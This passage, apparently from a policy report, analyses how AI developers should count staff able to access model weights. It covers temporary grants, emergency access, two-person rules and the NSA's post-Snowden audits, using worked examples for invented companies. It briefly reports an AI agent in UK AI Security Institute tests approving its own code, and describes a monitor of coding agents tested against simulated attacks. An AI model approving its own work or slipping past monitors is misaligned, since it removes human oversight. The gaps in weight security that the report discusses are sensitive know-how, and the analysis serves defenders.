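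The description is now more than two years old, and OpenAI called it a snapshot of a system that would change. The system ran on Microsoft's Azure. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, refers to protecting weights "across multiple cloud environments". OpenAI did not mention AccessManager when it announced in August 2026 that it had reduced standing privileges.

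Access can continue after a grant expires. If a researcher uses a four-hour grant to start a job that holds the weights for three weeks, and can still send commands to the job, they have access for three weeks. A count based on grant records would include them for only four hours.

### Logging in again every hour

Standing access continues after a login session expires. Under Anthropic's hourly login rule for privileged cloud identities, an employee with standing access might log in eight times during an eight-hour day and still have that access overnight.

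If a thief copies a one-hour session at a random moment, the session has half an hour left on average. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved networks, so a stolen session shouldn't work from the thief's own machines.

### Three counts of the same people

Suppose a fifth invented developer has 35 people with standing access to its weights and another 160 who are eligible for temporary access. It makes 40 four-hour grants a day, spread evenly over the 24 hours. No one has two grants at once, and nobody joins or leaves.

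The 40 grants provide 40 × 4 = 160 hours of access a day, so an average of 160 / 24, or about 7, people have a grant at any one time. This follows from Little's law, which states that the average number present equals the rate of arrival multiplied by the average length of stay. Adding the 35 gives a snapshot of about 42.

Over a quarter, the developer grants access about 3,600 times. If these grants go to 110 of the 160 eligible people, 35 + 110 = 145 people have access at some time in the quarter. The number who have access or could get it on request is 35 + 160 = 195.

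| Count | Figure | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| People with access at one moment | About 42 | How many accounts would give a thief immediate access? |
| People with access at any time in the quarter | 145 | Who could have taken a copy that leaked during the quarter? |
| People who could have access on request | 195 | How many people could get the weights if they tried? |

The snapshot count depends on the time of day. Grants probably cluster in working hours. If the developer made all 40 at an even rate between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., 20 people would have a grant in the late afternoon. The snapshot would be 55 at 4 p.m. and 35 at midnight, although the daily average would still be about 42. A developer should therefore publish the average, either alone or with the peak.

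For an investigation, the relevant period is when the leak could have happened. If investigators know the day, they have at most 35 + 40 = 75 people to consider, plus anyone whose earlier compute job still held the weights. If they know only the year, the list could exceed 195, because it would include people who have since left and their replacements.

The insider-risk formula uses the average number of people with access over the year, but this developer's average of 42 would be too low. Eligible employees have an opportunity all year because a dishonest one can choose when to request access. If the software automatically grants every eligible request, all 195 people belong in the formula. If a colleague has to approve requests, the 160 people who must request access belong on a separate line for those who need someone else's help.

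The quarterly count can also show which access rights people don't need. Fifty of the 160 eligible people made no request that quarter. Removing their eligibility would reduce the number who could get the weights from 195 to 145 and leave the snapshot count at 42. Some of the 50 may be backups for colleagues, but the rest could lose eligibility without any effect on their work.

Unused rights may be much more common than this example suggests. NHI Mgmt Group, citing a blog post by the vendor Sonrai Security, reports that 92 per cent of cloud identities with sensitive permissions had not used them in 90 days. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because the figure covers software as well as people and comes second-hand from a company that sells security products. If the same share held among the 160, only about 13 would have used their access.

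### Why the snapshot can fall on its own

Suppose that all 195 people had standing access a year ago, before the developer introduced temporary grants. The snapshot count has since fallen by 78 per cent, from 195 to 42, but the same 195 people could still get the weights.

The developer could halve the snapshot again by moving 25 of the 35 people with standing access to temporary access. If each of the 25 requests one four-hour grant a day, the daily total rises to 65 grants, which means about 11 people have temporary access at a time. With the 10 who keep standing access, the snapshot is 21. The number who could get the weights on request is still 195.

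Shortening grants from four hours to one would reduce the average number of holders from about 7 to about 2 if people needed only an hour. If the work still takes four hours, employees will request four grants instead of one, so the average will stay at about 7 and approvers will have 160 requests a day to read instead of 40.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both announced cuts in standing access, have not said how many people can still request access.

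### What shorter access prevents

The unchanged 195 is largely the wrong figure to emphasise, because a thief who steals credentials benefits only while they work. When all 195 people had standing access, their accounts provided 195 × 24 = 4,680 hours of live access a day. Now the 35 people who still have standing access provide 840 hours and the temporary grants provide 160, for a total of 1,000.

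A thief who copies the session of a randomly chosen eligible employee at a random moment now has a one in 24 chance of finding an active grant. If there is one, it will have two hours left on average. A thief who can submit requests from the employee's account is in a stronger position, but each request leaves a record and gives somebody a chance to refuse it.

Time limits also work well with limits on outgoing data. At ten megabits per second, 18 gigabytes can leave during a four-hour grant, which is less than 1 per cent of a two-terabyte model. A thief would need 112 grants to take out the whole file. At one gigabit per second, 1.8 terabytes could leave during a single grant, so the time limit would do little on its own. This assumes that the system stops a transfer when the grant expires. A system that checks permission only when a transfer begins would let it finish.

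Further cuts to the 1,000 hours would help most if they targeted standing access. Halving every grant to two hours would remove 80 hours of live access a day. Moving four people from standing to temporary access would remove 96 hours, minus the few hours of grants they then requested.

So the snapshot, or better, the hours of live access, is a good measure of exposure to stolen sessions but a poor one for a dishonest employee, or for a thief who controls an employee's account for weeks and can wait for the next grant of access.

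### Emergency access

Developers need emergency access, also called break-glass access, partly because the software that grants temporary access can fail, and then nobody can request the rights needed to repair it. Developers therefore usually keep a route that works without the normal approval. This can be an override in the access system, or a separate account with powerful rights whose credentials stay in a safe until needed.

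The people with emergency access are typically on-call engineers, the staff who run the login systems, and a few security managers. The count should include everyone who can get the credentials for a shared emergency account, such as anyone who can open the safe where they are kept.

Emergency access can be used at any hour without anyone's approval, so for counting purposes it is standing access. The people who hold it are easy to leave out. A search of the weights folder's permissions may not find them, because the emergency right may belong to a general administrator role. A count based on use will miss them in any quarter without an emergency. The holders may not think of themselves as having access to weights, since the right exists for restoring a service.

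Suppose that 20 people at the fifth developer have emergency access to the weights. Eight are among the 35 with standing access, 7 are among the 160 eligible for access grants, and 5 are in neither group. The number of people who can get the weights at any moment without approval rises from 35 to 47, and the number who could get them at all rises from 195 to 200. The 7 eligible people add to the first number just as the 5 new ones do, because they no longer need approval.

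Developers often protect emergency access with an alert to the security team and a review after each use. These controls may justify treating the 20 people with emergency access as less risky than people with ordinary standing access. They don't justify leaving the 20 out of the count, because an alert prevents a theft only if somebody responds before a full copy of the weights leaves.

OpenAI's new rules for monitoring its AI models suggest how long a developer might take to respond to misused emergency access. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a developer responded to misused emergency access at the same speed, the thief could have an hour to copy the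 weights. That is enough time to copy 4.5 gigabytes at ten megabits per second, or 450 gigabytes at one gigabit per second, which is more than enough for a two-terabyte model that the thief had compressed to a tenth of its size.

Reviewing emergency access the next day can't stop a theft, though it may deter an employee who wants to keep their job. It will not deter someone about to leave the country or a thief using another person's credentials. An alert also loses its value if someone using the emergency role can switch it off. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledges simple ways to disable the company's internal monitoring of AI use, so it is worth checking whether emergency alerts can be disabled too. A developer can test these safeguards by using emergency access without warning and timing the response.

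Alerts about emergency access also become less useful the more often people use it. A security team can question each use if there are two a quarter, but at three a day the alerts become routine. Anthropic has seen this happen with Claude Code, its programming agent, which usually shows employees unfamiliar commands before running them. According to Anthropic's February report, these reviews appear weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless. Tightening the rules for temporary access can make the problem worse if employees start using emergency access for ordinary work.

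Neither OpenAI's 2024 post nor Anthropic's list of controls describes an emergency procedure or gives figures for emergency use. OpenAI says that research sometimes makes it "vital to allow exceptions", with other controls to compensate. These exceptions aren't emergency access, but a count based on AccessManager's records would miss anyone whose exception lets them bypass it. Anthropic redacted part of a footnote to its rule that a second employee must approve requests for weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has an emergency override.

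Some systems, such as Amazon's Nitro, are designed without an emergency route. A developer that keeps one should publish, on its own line, how many people can use it, how many times it was used in the period and how long somebody typically took to respond. For the fifth developer, that line might be 20 people, 3 uses in the quarter and a typical response time of 12 minutes.

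## Counting when two people must approve

People with emergency access can skip the approval that other employees need. If everyone else needs a colleague's approval for each request, the number of them who can reach the weights alone may be zero, even though dozens could do so with one colleague's help. A headcount doesn't show this, so a developer with a *two-person rule* also has to count the groups of people who can reach the weights together.

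### Approving a request and watching the work

The US military has long applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Two authorised people must be present whenever either could reach the weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or forbidden act by the other.

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes a two-person rule for computer commands, called dual authorisation. Two authorised people must approve a command before it can run, and each organisation chooses which commands this covers, according to *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, myctrl.tools' copy of the control. The guidance suggests rotating who approves, to make collusion harder, and advises caution about requiring two approvals where an emergency needs an immediate response.

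The catalogue also offers dual authorisation for specific actions. NIST lists versions for destroying backups and wiping storage media, Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces one for moving or deleting audit records, and *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces one for changing a system. These mostly guard against damage. A developer that adopted only these versions would make its weights hard to delete but no harder to copy, so it also has to put reading the weights on its own list of commands that need two approvals. The version for system changes requires both people to have the expertise to judge whether the change is correct, while the general control requires only that they are authorised.

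Anthropic had its own two-person rule by May 2025. The rule matches the company's 2024 plan for temporary access, in which a second person authorises each request. Anthropic said the aim was to make it less likely that compromising any one account would expose the weights. By February 2026 the rule also covered what Anthropic called "other sensitive resources".

Anthropic's approver acts when the request arrives, and neither description of Anthropic's process mentions anyone watching what the employee does next. An approver who is deceived when approving the request may have no later chance to intervene. The nuclear two-person rule keeps the second person present throughout.

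### Listing the smallest groups that can succeed

In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented *secret sharing*, which splits a secret such as an encryption key among several people so that they must cooperate to recover it. In Shamir's method for two people, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the line. One point is consistent with every possible key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. Computers use remainders after division instead of a drawn line, which ensures that one point reveals nothing about the key. If three people must cooperate, a parabola replaces the line.

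Listing the smallest groups that can recover the key is enough to describe who can recover it, because any larger group that contains one of them can recover it too. The same kind of list works for approvals, although an administrator can switch off an approval rule but can't change the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the first invented developer requires its 25 researchers, who can read and decrypt the stored weights, to request access each time. One other person must approve each request, and 12 of the 25 are allowed to approve. A pair can get the weights if at least one of them is an approver, because the other can make the request. The 25 researchers form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. The 13 who can't approve form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs among themselves, so 300 − 78 = 222 pairs can get the weights.

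Now suppose each request needs two approvals. A group of three succeeds if at least two of its members are approvers. The 12 approvers form 66 pairs, and each pair could work with any of the 13 non-approvers, giving 858 groups. Another 220 groups consist of three approvers, for a total of 1,078.

| Approvals needed | Smallest group that can succeed | Number of such groups | Share of all groups that size |
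|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 person | 25 | 100% |
| One | 2 people | 222 | 74% |
| Two | 3 people | 1,078 | 47% |

The number of groups rises from 25 to 1,078 as the control gets stronger. A developer should therefore report the size of the smallest group first, then the number of groups, as in "two people must cooperate, and 222 pairs could do it".

The approvers' accounts matter most, because each approver belongs to 24 of the 222 pairs and everyone else belongs to 12. Cutting the number of approvers from 12 to 3 would leave 69 pairs, but each approver would have four times as many requests to read.

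An ordinary count may also leave out some approvers. If 5 managers can approve requests but can't open the weights, they add 5 × 25 = 125 pairs, for a total of 347. The number of people in at least one pair rises from 25 to 30.

### Collusion and careless approval

The rule assumes that malicious collusion between authorised people is "much less likely than one person engaging alone in inappropriate behavior", as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* puts it. That is plausible, and a rough calculation shows how much difference it could make.

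Suppose again, for illustration, that each person has a one in 1,000 chance each year of trying to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. With no approval rule, the chance that at least one of the 25 tries is about 2.5 per cent. With one approval, theft by collusion requires both people in one of the 222 pairs to be dishonest, and the chance of that is about 0.02 per cent. With two approvals, it is about one in a million. These figures are too low if dishonest employees recruit their colleagues, or if one attacker takes over several accounts.

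They also assume that an honest approver always refuses a dishonest request. If approvers instead let 10 per cent of such requests through, one dishonest researcher can succeed without an accomplice, and the yearly chance of that is about 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 per cent, eleven times the chance of collusion. Carelessness becomes a bigger risk than collusion once approvers let through more than about 0.9 per cent of dishonest requests.

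A requester who can choose the approver has even better odds. If each of the 12 approvers independently had a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad request, a requester who asked them all in turn would succeed 72 per cent of the time. The developer can prevent this by assigning approvers at random and sending every refusal to the security team.

### What lets one person through

An administrator who can edit the approval policy can remove the two-person requirement and act alone, so the smallest group that can get access has one member. If the invented developer has 2 such administrators outside the 25, it should report 2 people who can act alone and then the 222 pairs. Requiring two people to approve any change to the policy would fix this. The audit log records any change, as long as the administrator can't delete the entry. Guidance in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53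 AC-5* separates the people who administer access from those who administer audits for this kind of reason.

Emergency access also reduces the number of people needed to one. NIST accepts that activating an emergency account may bypass normal authorisation, and distinguishes these accounts from "accounts of last resort", which stay available and have no automatic expiry. When somebody uses either kind to read the weights, the log contains a read with no matching approval. An unused account appears only in the list of accounts.

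Long sessions are harder to classify. Two people take part, but an approver who grants a week's access approves everything the requester does that week without seeing it. Anthropic's permissions expire, though it has not published how long they last. The length of each grant and the amount of data read under it help show whether the approver knew what they were approving. A request to check a file's format, for example, shouldn't lead to a two-terabyte read.

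One person may also control both accounts, as the AI agent did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests when it approved its own code. Signs of this in the records include both accounts logging in from the same device, approvals regularly arriving seconds after requests, and an account only ever approving one colleague. None of these is proof, since teammates often approve each other's work quickly. The developer can match most accounts to names before counting pairs, but a stolen account would still be matched to its owner. A service account that approves requests automatically is not a second person.

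Finally, the two-person rule may not cover every route to the weights. The invented developer's 18 on-call engineers can reach the loaded weights without going through the storage service, so the smallest group that can reach the model's weights is still one person. Comparing the storage log with the approvals would expose unapproved reads of the file, but not access to the weights in a machine's memory. To find out who has that access, the developer has to check who has administrator rights.

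Cloud companies' systems may be another gap. Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person and "access approval controls for model deployments", but did not specify whether a cloud company's operator needs a second person's approval to reach the weights. Anthropic also planned to track how promptly it resolved exceptions to its controls, but does not appear to have published the results.

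### The NSA's rule after 2013

The best-documented attempt to introduce a two-person rule at a large organisation is at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, responded with a two-person system. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the general idea was that no employee or contractor could access sensitive information without another employee's approval.

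The rule for data centres and machine rooms was one of 40 security initiatives that the NSA began in June 2013. By June 2015, the deadline its director had set, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General then tested seven that it considered higher risk and reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Its auditors worked from January to July 2016 and visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

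The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that the NSA had effectively implemented two of the seven initiatives, partially implemented two, including two-person access, and failed to implement three effectively. The auditors found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Unlocked racks weaken a rule that controls entry to the room, because anyone already inside can reach the equipment.

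The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the breach and made extensive progress in a short time. The auditors accepted that the situation was urgent but thought the agency should have planned how to measure completion. Without such a plan, it had reported some initiatives as complete when they were only partly done. A developer could make the same mistake by announcing a two-person rule when it switches on the approval software, before checking which routes to the weights the software covers.

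The problem lasted for years, even though the agency had an unusually strong reason to get the rule right. In July 2018, Nextgov reported that the agency's inspector general had found that the two-person controls on data centres and equipment rooms were still not properly implemented. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later, and *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) still listed it among the shortcomings in February 2022, more than eight years after the breach.

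These findings are good evidence that a two-person rule can exist for years without working properly, but they don't give a failure rate. The auditors chose their four sites without statistical sampling, so we can't generalize from the three with unlocked racks to the whole agency. Much of the 2016 report is redacted and the later public findings are only a line or two long, so the public record doesn't show how many rooms lacked the control or how often somebody entered alone. The NSA's rule also protected rooms, whereas Anthropic's covers requests made through software, which can block an unapproved request more reliably than a door can keep out someone who is alone.

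### Whether approvers check

No AI developer appears to have published how many requests for access to model weights its approvers refuse, how long they spend on each, or how many bad requests they approve. The available evidence comes from other settings and mostly concerns whether organisations keep proper records or have enough staff.

The US Department of Defense's inspector general audited five ballistic missile defence sites in a report dated April 2018. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), all five fell short in keeping records of why people had access. Without a recorded reason, nobody can check later whether an approver had a good one, though this doesn't show that the approvals were wrong. Five sites are too few to say much about approvers elsewhere.

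The 2016 NSA audit recommended procedures to make approvers use consistent processes, based on the needs of the agency's work, when they granted privileged access or the authority to move data on removable media. The agency agreed, but the auditors noted that it had not identified specific actions. After the breach, the NSA had removed some users' privileges and required a justification to restore them, yet the number of privileged users rose steadily once this re-enrolment began. The rise could be due to careless approvers or a growing workload, and the audit doesn't establish which.

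Requiring a second person's approval also takes staff time. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 found that one process had too few staff to perform two-person validations consistently. That process selects collection sites for surveillance targets and doesn't grant access to files, but a developer with hundreds of access requests a day could face the same shortage.

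The closest evidence from an AI developer is about Claude Code. Anthropic thinks employees review unfamiliar commands poorly because almost every command is harmless. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may take more care, but they still see few bad requests. If one request in 10,000 were dishonest, an approver who handled three each working day would see a dishonest one about every 13 years.

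Anthropic appears to have tested automated reviewers more thoroughly than human ones. In an early pilot evaluation, it tested the model that monitors its coding agents on simulated attacks. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 subtle scenarios, all 37 in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, 98 per cent of 46 from outside researchers, and all five real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack. Most of the cases were artificial, so the monitor might do worse against a determined opponent. Even so, a developer would need figures like these for its human approvers.

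A developer could test its approvers as it would its code reviewers, by planting requests that they ought to refuse. If they refuse all of 30 planted requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, roughly where carelessness stops outweighing collusion in the invented example, would take about 300 planted requests, all refused.

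## One invented developer counted under eight definitions

Planted requests test approvers only on routes that require approval, and a real company also has routes that don't. Each earlier invented developer had only some kinds of route, but the one counted here has them all. It has 3,000 employees. The company and its figures are invented to show the method and are not estimates for any real developer.

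| | Definition | People on the list | Already in the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Can read the stored file | 40 | – | 40 |
| B | Can read the file and decrypt it | 25 | – | 25 |
| C | Plus administrators who can grant themselves both rights | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| D | Plus people eligible for temporary access | 160 | 0 | 195 |
| E | Plus people who can run code beside loaded weights | 600 | 90 | 705 |
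| F | Plus machine administrators | 120 | 70 | 755 |
| G | Plus people who control pipelines that read the weights | 260 | 155 | 860 |
| H | Plus outside staff | 400 | 0 | 1,260 |

From row C onwards, each row adds the people on a new list who are not already in the total. The developer also has 18 service accounts that can read the weights, and it reports them separately.

### From 40 people to 1,260

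Row A lists the 40 people with read permission on the storage folder. Fifteen of them can't use the decryption key, so row B has 25. This is the only step that lowers the total. The 15 belong on a separate line for people who have read permission or use of the key but not both, unless they appear on a later list.

Row C adds people who don't have permission to open the weights today but could give it to themselves. Five of the 15 administrators are already among the 25, so the total rises by 10. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 lists this problem, privilege escalation, as one of six ways to attack its weights, and describes attackers "with legitimate but limited access" who expand their reach. Ten people hardly change the total, but a developer can find them only by searching for chains of permissions that lead to the weights.

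Row D adds 160 employees who can request temporary access. None of them has standing access, so none has already been counted, and the total rises to 195. Suppose for now that software grants every eligible request automatically, so all 195 can get the stored weights without anyone's help. A developer that looked only at its storage, keys and access-request system would stop counting here.

Row E more than triples the count. It covers the 600 researchers and engineers, a fifth of the company, who can submit their own code in a job that loads the weights. Ninety of them are among the 195, and the other 510 may never have had any permission on the storage folder.

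The next two lists overlap much more with the total. Many machine administrators also run jobs on the machines they look after, so their list of 120 adds only 50 people. Of the 260 people who can change what a deployment pipeline does, 155 are already counted, and the other 105 have no other route to the weights.

The 400 outside staff in row H are employees of cloud and hardware companies who can reach the developer's weights or the machines that hold them. None of them works for the developer, so none is counted in the earlier rows. The developer should publish the two groups separately, as 860 employees and 400 outside staff, rather than as a total of 1,260 people.

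Adding up lists B to H without matching names gives 25 + 15 + 160 + 600 + 120 + 260 + 400 = 1,580, which is 320 too many. An engineer who runs jobs, administers a cluster and maintains a copying job would be counted three times.

The share of employees with access is under 1 per cent in row B, 6.5 per cent in row D and 29 per cent in row G. Greenblatt complained that outsiders didn't know this share for Anthropic. Anthropic's phrase "relatively small number of employees" would fit row B well but row G poorly.

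### Which choices move the total most

The largest total, 1,260, is about 50 times the smallest, 25. Counting people who can run code beside the weights adds 510, and counting outside staff adds 400. Together these make up 74 per cent of the increase. Counting people eligible for temporary access adds 160, pipelines 105, machine administrators 50, and administrators who can grant themselves access 10.

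But these increments depend on the order of the rows. A person with three routes adds to the total only at the first one. The storage and key routes come first in the table, so they look more important than they are. Of the 195 people in row D, 90 can also run code beside loaded weights, and another 35 administer machines or control pipelines. Only 70 have no other route. If the developer left out the first four definitions, the total would fall from 1,260 to 1,190.

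This affects how much a developer gains from following RAND's advice to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. The invented developer could remove all 195 people's rights to the folder and the key, and 790 employees would still have a route to the weights. RAND's plan for SL3 avoids this by restricting every interface to every copy, but a developer that followed only the headline advice might restrict only the folder.

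The count under Anthropic's footnote on sophisticated insiders also depends on how you read it. Taken literally, "access to systems that process model weights", whether persistent or on request, covers roughly the 755 employees in row F. Adding outside staff gives 1,155. Karnofsky had in mind people with authorised access to the weights, which at the invented developer might mean only 185 people, the 25 in row B and the 160 eligible employees.

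A promise to minimise access is ambiguous in the same way. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected its controls to include "weight access minimization and monitoring", without specifying whose access. The invented developer could cut row B from 25 to 15 in the same quarter that it hired 100 researchers who run code beside the weights. Access would then have fallen under row B's definition but risen under any definition that counts those researchers.

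### A two-person rule that covers two routes

Suppose the invented developer now requires a second employee to approve every use of the storage and key routes. The rule covers reading the folder, using the key, and changing the policies that protect either, and no emergency access bypasses it. The developer announces that nobody can download the weights alone.

The statement is true of the stored file, and the 70 people with no other route now need a colleague's help. The other 125 people in row D and the 665 employees added in rows E to G can still use their access to running machines or pipelines. So 790 employees can still act alone, down from 860, though a reader would probably take the announcement to mean that none can.

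The developer could defend the word "download", since reading weights from a machine's memory isn't downloading a file. But few readers would notice the distinction, and a thief could get the weights either way.

The approval requirement for people also doesn't apply to programs. A model server that restarts at night has to fetch the weights even if no colleague is awake to approve the request, so its service account reads the file without approval. Whoever controls the server's code or settings benefits from that exemption.

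The rule still helps more than the drop from 860 to 790 suggests. The storage folder holds a complete copy of the model, whereas a person working from loaded weights may have to assemble them from several machines. The rule takes the most convenient route away from 195 people, though 125 of them keep a less convenient one. It does little against an attacker who takes over the account of one of the other 665.

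Anthropic hasn't said which "other sensitive resources" fall under its two-person rule. If they include the machines that hold loaded weights, the rule would cover much of rows E and F.

OpenAI has made a similarly narrow statement about storage, though in answer to a different question. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report from late 2026, people familiar with the company said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI replied that this repository doesn't contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls.

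That reply is relevant to row A but not to row G, which depends on who can change the software that reads the weights. Three of the sources said that employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes for testing new models, and that the changes did not always get a security test. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. None of the sources claimed that a modified tool could read weights, so OpenAI's figure for row G could be small.

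The same report gives a reason to count these people anyway. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the repository. An intruder who can read the code but not change it still learns which programs fetch the weights and perhaps who maintains them.

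### Real and apparent reductions

The easiest way for the invented developer to improve its figures is to reclassify people. Suppose it goes back to automatic approval and moves the 25 people in row B from standing to temporary access. Row B falls to zero, and the developer can truthfully announce that nobody has standing permission to read and decrypt the weights. Row C falls by only 20, from 35 to 15, because five of the 25 are administrators who can still grant themselves the rights. Row D stays at 195, but now consists of 15 people with standing access and 180 who are eligible. The later rows don't change either.

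The snapshot also falls, as it did when the fifth invented developer made the same change, and a stolen login is less likely to lead straight to the stored file. But some of the 20 people who gave up standing access can probably still run code beside loaded weights, and stealing one of their logins gives a thief the same route to the weights as before. No employee has lost a route to the weights, and no one who could reach them alone now needs a colleague's help.

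A restricted interface is a real improvement. The developer finds that 60 of the 510 people added in row E need raw access, mostly to debug training runs or study the model's internal workings. The other 450 move to an interface that runs only reviewed functions. Row E falls from 705 to 255 (195 + 60).

The final count falls by less than 450 if some of the 450 are also on the machine-administrator or pipeline lists. The developer had removed them from those lists as duplicates and now has to put them back. The two lists contain 70 + 155 = 225 duplicates, and at least 35 of these belong to the people from row D who don't run code, so at most 190 of the 450 can have a second route. The number of employees with a route therefore falls from 860 to between 410 and 600. The developer can find the exact figure only by redoing the whole count, and a press release that subtracted 450 from 860 could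 be too low by as many as 190 people.

The table compares four changes. Each starts from the original position except the fourth row, which extends the third.

| Change | What the developer could truthfully announce | Employees with a route | Employees who can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 860 | 860 |
| Move 25 people to temporary access | Nobody has standing permission to read and decrypt the weights | 860 | 860 |
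| Two-person rule for storage and keys | Nobody can download the weights alone | 860 | 790 |
| Two-person rule for pipeline changes as well | Every pipeline change needs a second person | 860 | 685 |
| Restricted interface for 450 people | 450 fewer people can run their own code beside the weights | 410 to 600 | 410 to 600 |

The two announcements containing the word "nobody" sound strongest but accompany the smallest reductions in access. The interface reduces access the most, but its announcement sounds the least impressive because it draws attention to the people who had raw access before and the 60 who still do.

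Extending the two-person rule to pipelines removes the 105 people who had no other route, if nobody can bypass the review. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025 for code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure. It required additional reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and a named team to own each critical part of the code. It is unclear how many people could still make the other changes alone.

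Combining the interface with both two-person rules would reduce the number of people who could act alone far more than any one of these measures. The people who could still act alone would be the 60 with raw access, the 90 from row D who also run their own code, and the 120 machine administrators. Between 50 and 120 of the administrators are not among the other 150, so the total would be between 200 and 270. Even then, the 150 people running their own code would exceed the 100 whom RAND suggested allowing at SL3.

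The 450 people go back into the count if the weights can leak through the interface, and the people who maintain the interface have to be on the pipeline list. A developer that built it with a new team of 12 would remove 450 people from the count and add 12, which is still worthwhile.

It is less certain that a real company could cut access from 510 people to 60 without badly slowing its research. Anthropic has been testing a related and more drastic measure, moving work onto isolated networks. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that early discussions had left it sceptical that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had changed its mind enough to build prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and it planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. It has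 not published the results of those measurements. It also said it had put other work ahead of giving the prototypes matching physical security.

### The hardest figures to establish

Rows A and B come from an export of permissions, which a developer can repeat in an afternoon, but it is hard to know whether the export covers every copy. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers' weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though that will probably become rarer. A copy on a laptop doesn't appear in any storage policy, and anyone who can unlock the laptop has access to the weights.

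Row D should be easy to count if all requests go through one system, and row F if the developer manages its machines centrally. Rows E, G and H are much harder.

For row E, the developer has to work out which jobs load real weights. Permission to use a cluster isn't enough to count someone, because many jobs there train small models or process data. The developer can list every job that loaded the weights in the past quarter and find everyone who could have submitted or changed it. This misses people who had the right but didn't use it, so the developer also has to compare the result with the cluster's permissions.

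Row G is probably the hardest to count of the figures that depend only on the developer's own records. Someone who has since left may have written the script that moves checkpoints between sites, and the script's settings may be in a file that no inventory lists. Anthropic's roadmap suggests that even a large, security-conscious developer doesn't yet have the necessary records. As of 19 October 2026, the roadmap still listed "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" as a goal for 1 January 2027. Such records would cover far more than access to weights, so Anthropic may already know who controls the programs that read the weights.

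Row H depends on other companies' records. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had access to cameras, or to tamper-proof logs of who had physically approached every machine holding Claude's weights. Even with both, he argued, Anthropic could do little to confirm that it was seeing the right machines. He was guessing about the arrangements, which Anthropic has not described. But the difficulty of confirming the records applies to any developer that rents machines, because the machines' owner supplies the evidence about its own staff.

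Outside staff are also hard to match across companies. If two cloud companies use the same repair contractor and report only totals, the developer can't tell whether 20 technicians at each are 40 different people or the same 20. The figure of 400 is therefore an upper limit unless somebody has compared the names.

The figure is likely to change. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to secure as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the platforms that run on them, because it is building its own data centres and using more machines that don't run a cloud company's software. If the invented developer did the same and hired 100 of the 400 outside staff to run its buildings, its employee count would rise from 860 to 960 with no change in who could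 touch the machines.

Of the three hard figures, a developer with limited time should start with the number of people who run code beside the weights, because an undercount there could change the total most. Suppose that each list is missing a fifth of the people who belong on it, and that the missing people overlap with the rest of the count at the same rate as the others. The pipeline list would be short by 65 people, but they would add only about 26 to the total, because most would already be there by another route. The code list would be short by 150 people, who would add about 128. The outside staff list would be short by 100, all of whom would be new to the total.

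## Stating the count and checking it

A developer that knows how reliable each of its lists is can say so when it publishes a count. After introducing the two-person rule for its stored file and key, the invented developer might publish this statement:

> On 1 October 2026, 860 of our 3,000 employees could read the weights of our most capable model in usable form, either immediately or by requesting access. Of these, 790 could do so without anyone else's approval, and 70 needed one colleague's approval. The figures cover every stored or loaded copy we know of, including late checkpoints. Up to 400 people at cloud and hardware companies could also reach the weights or the machines that hold them, and 18 service accounts could read the weights. We have not lowered any figure to allow for limits on outgoing data.

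A short table would give the definition behind the figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The most capable model: all known stored and loaded copies, including late checkpoints |
| Ability | Read the weights in usable form |
| Population | 3,000 employees, with outside staff on a separate line |
| Period | A single day, including people who could have got access that day by requesting it |
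| Smallest sufficient group | One employee |
| Exclusions | People who can only send prompts; people who have the encrypted file or the key but not both; cloud companies' executives; outside programmers whose code runs beside the weights |
| Date | Permissions exported on 1 October 2026; next count due on 1 January 2027 |

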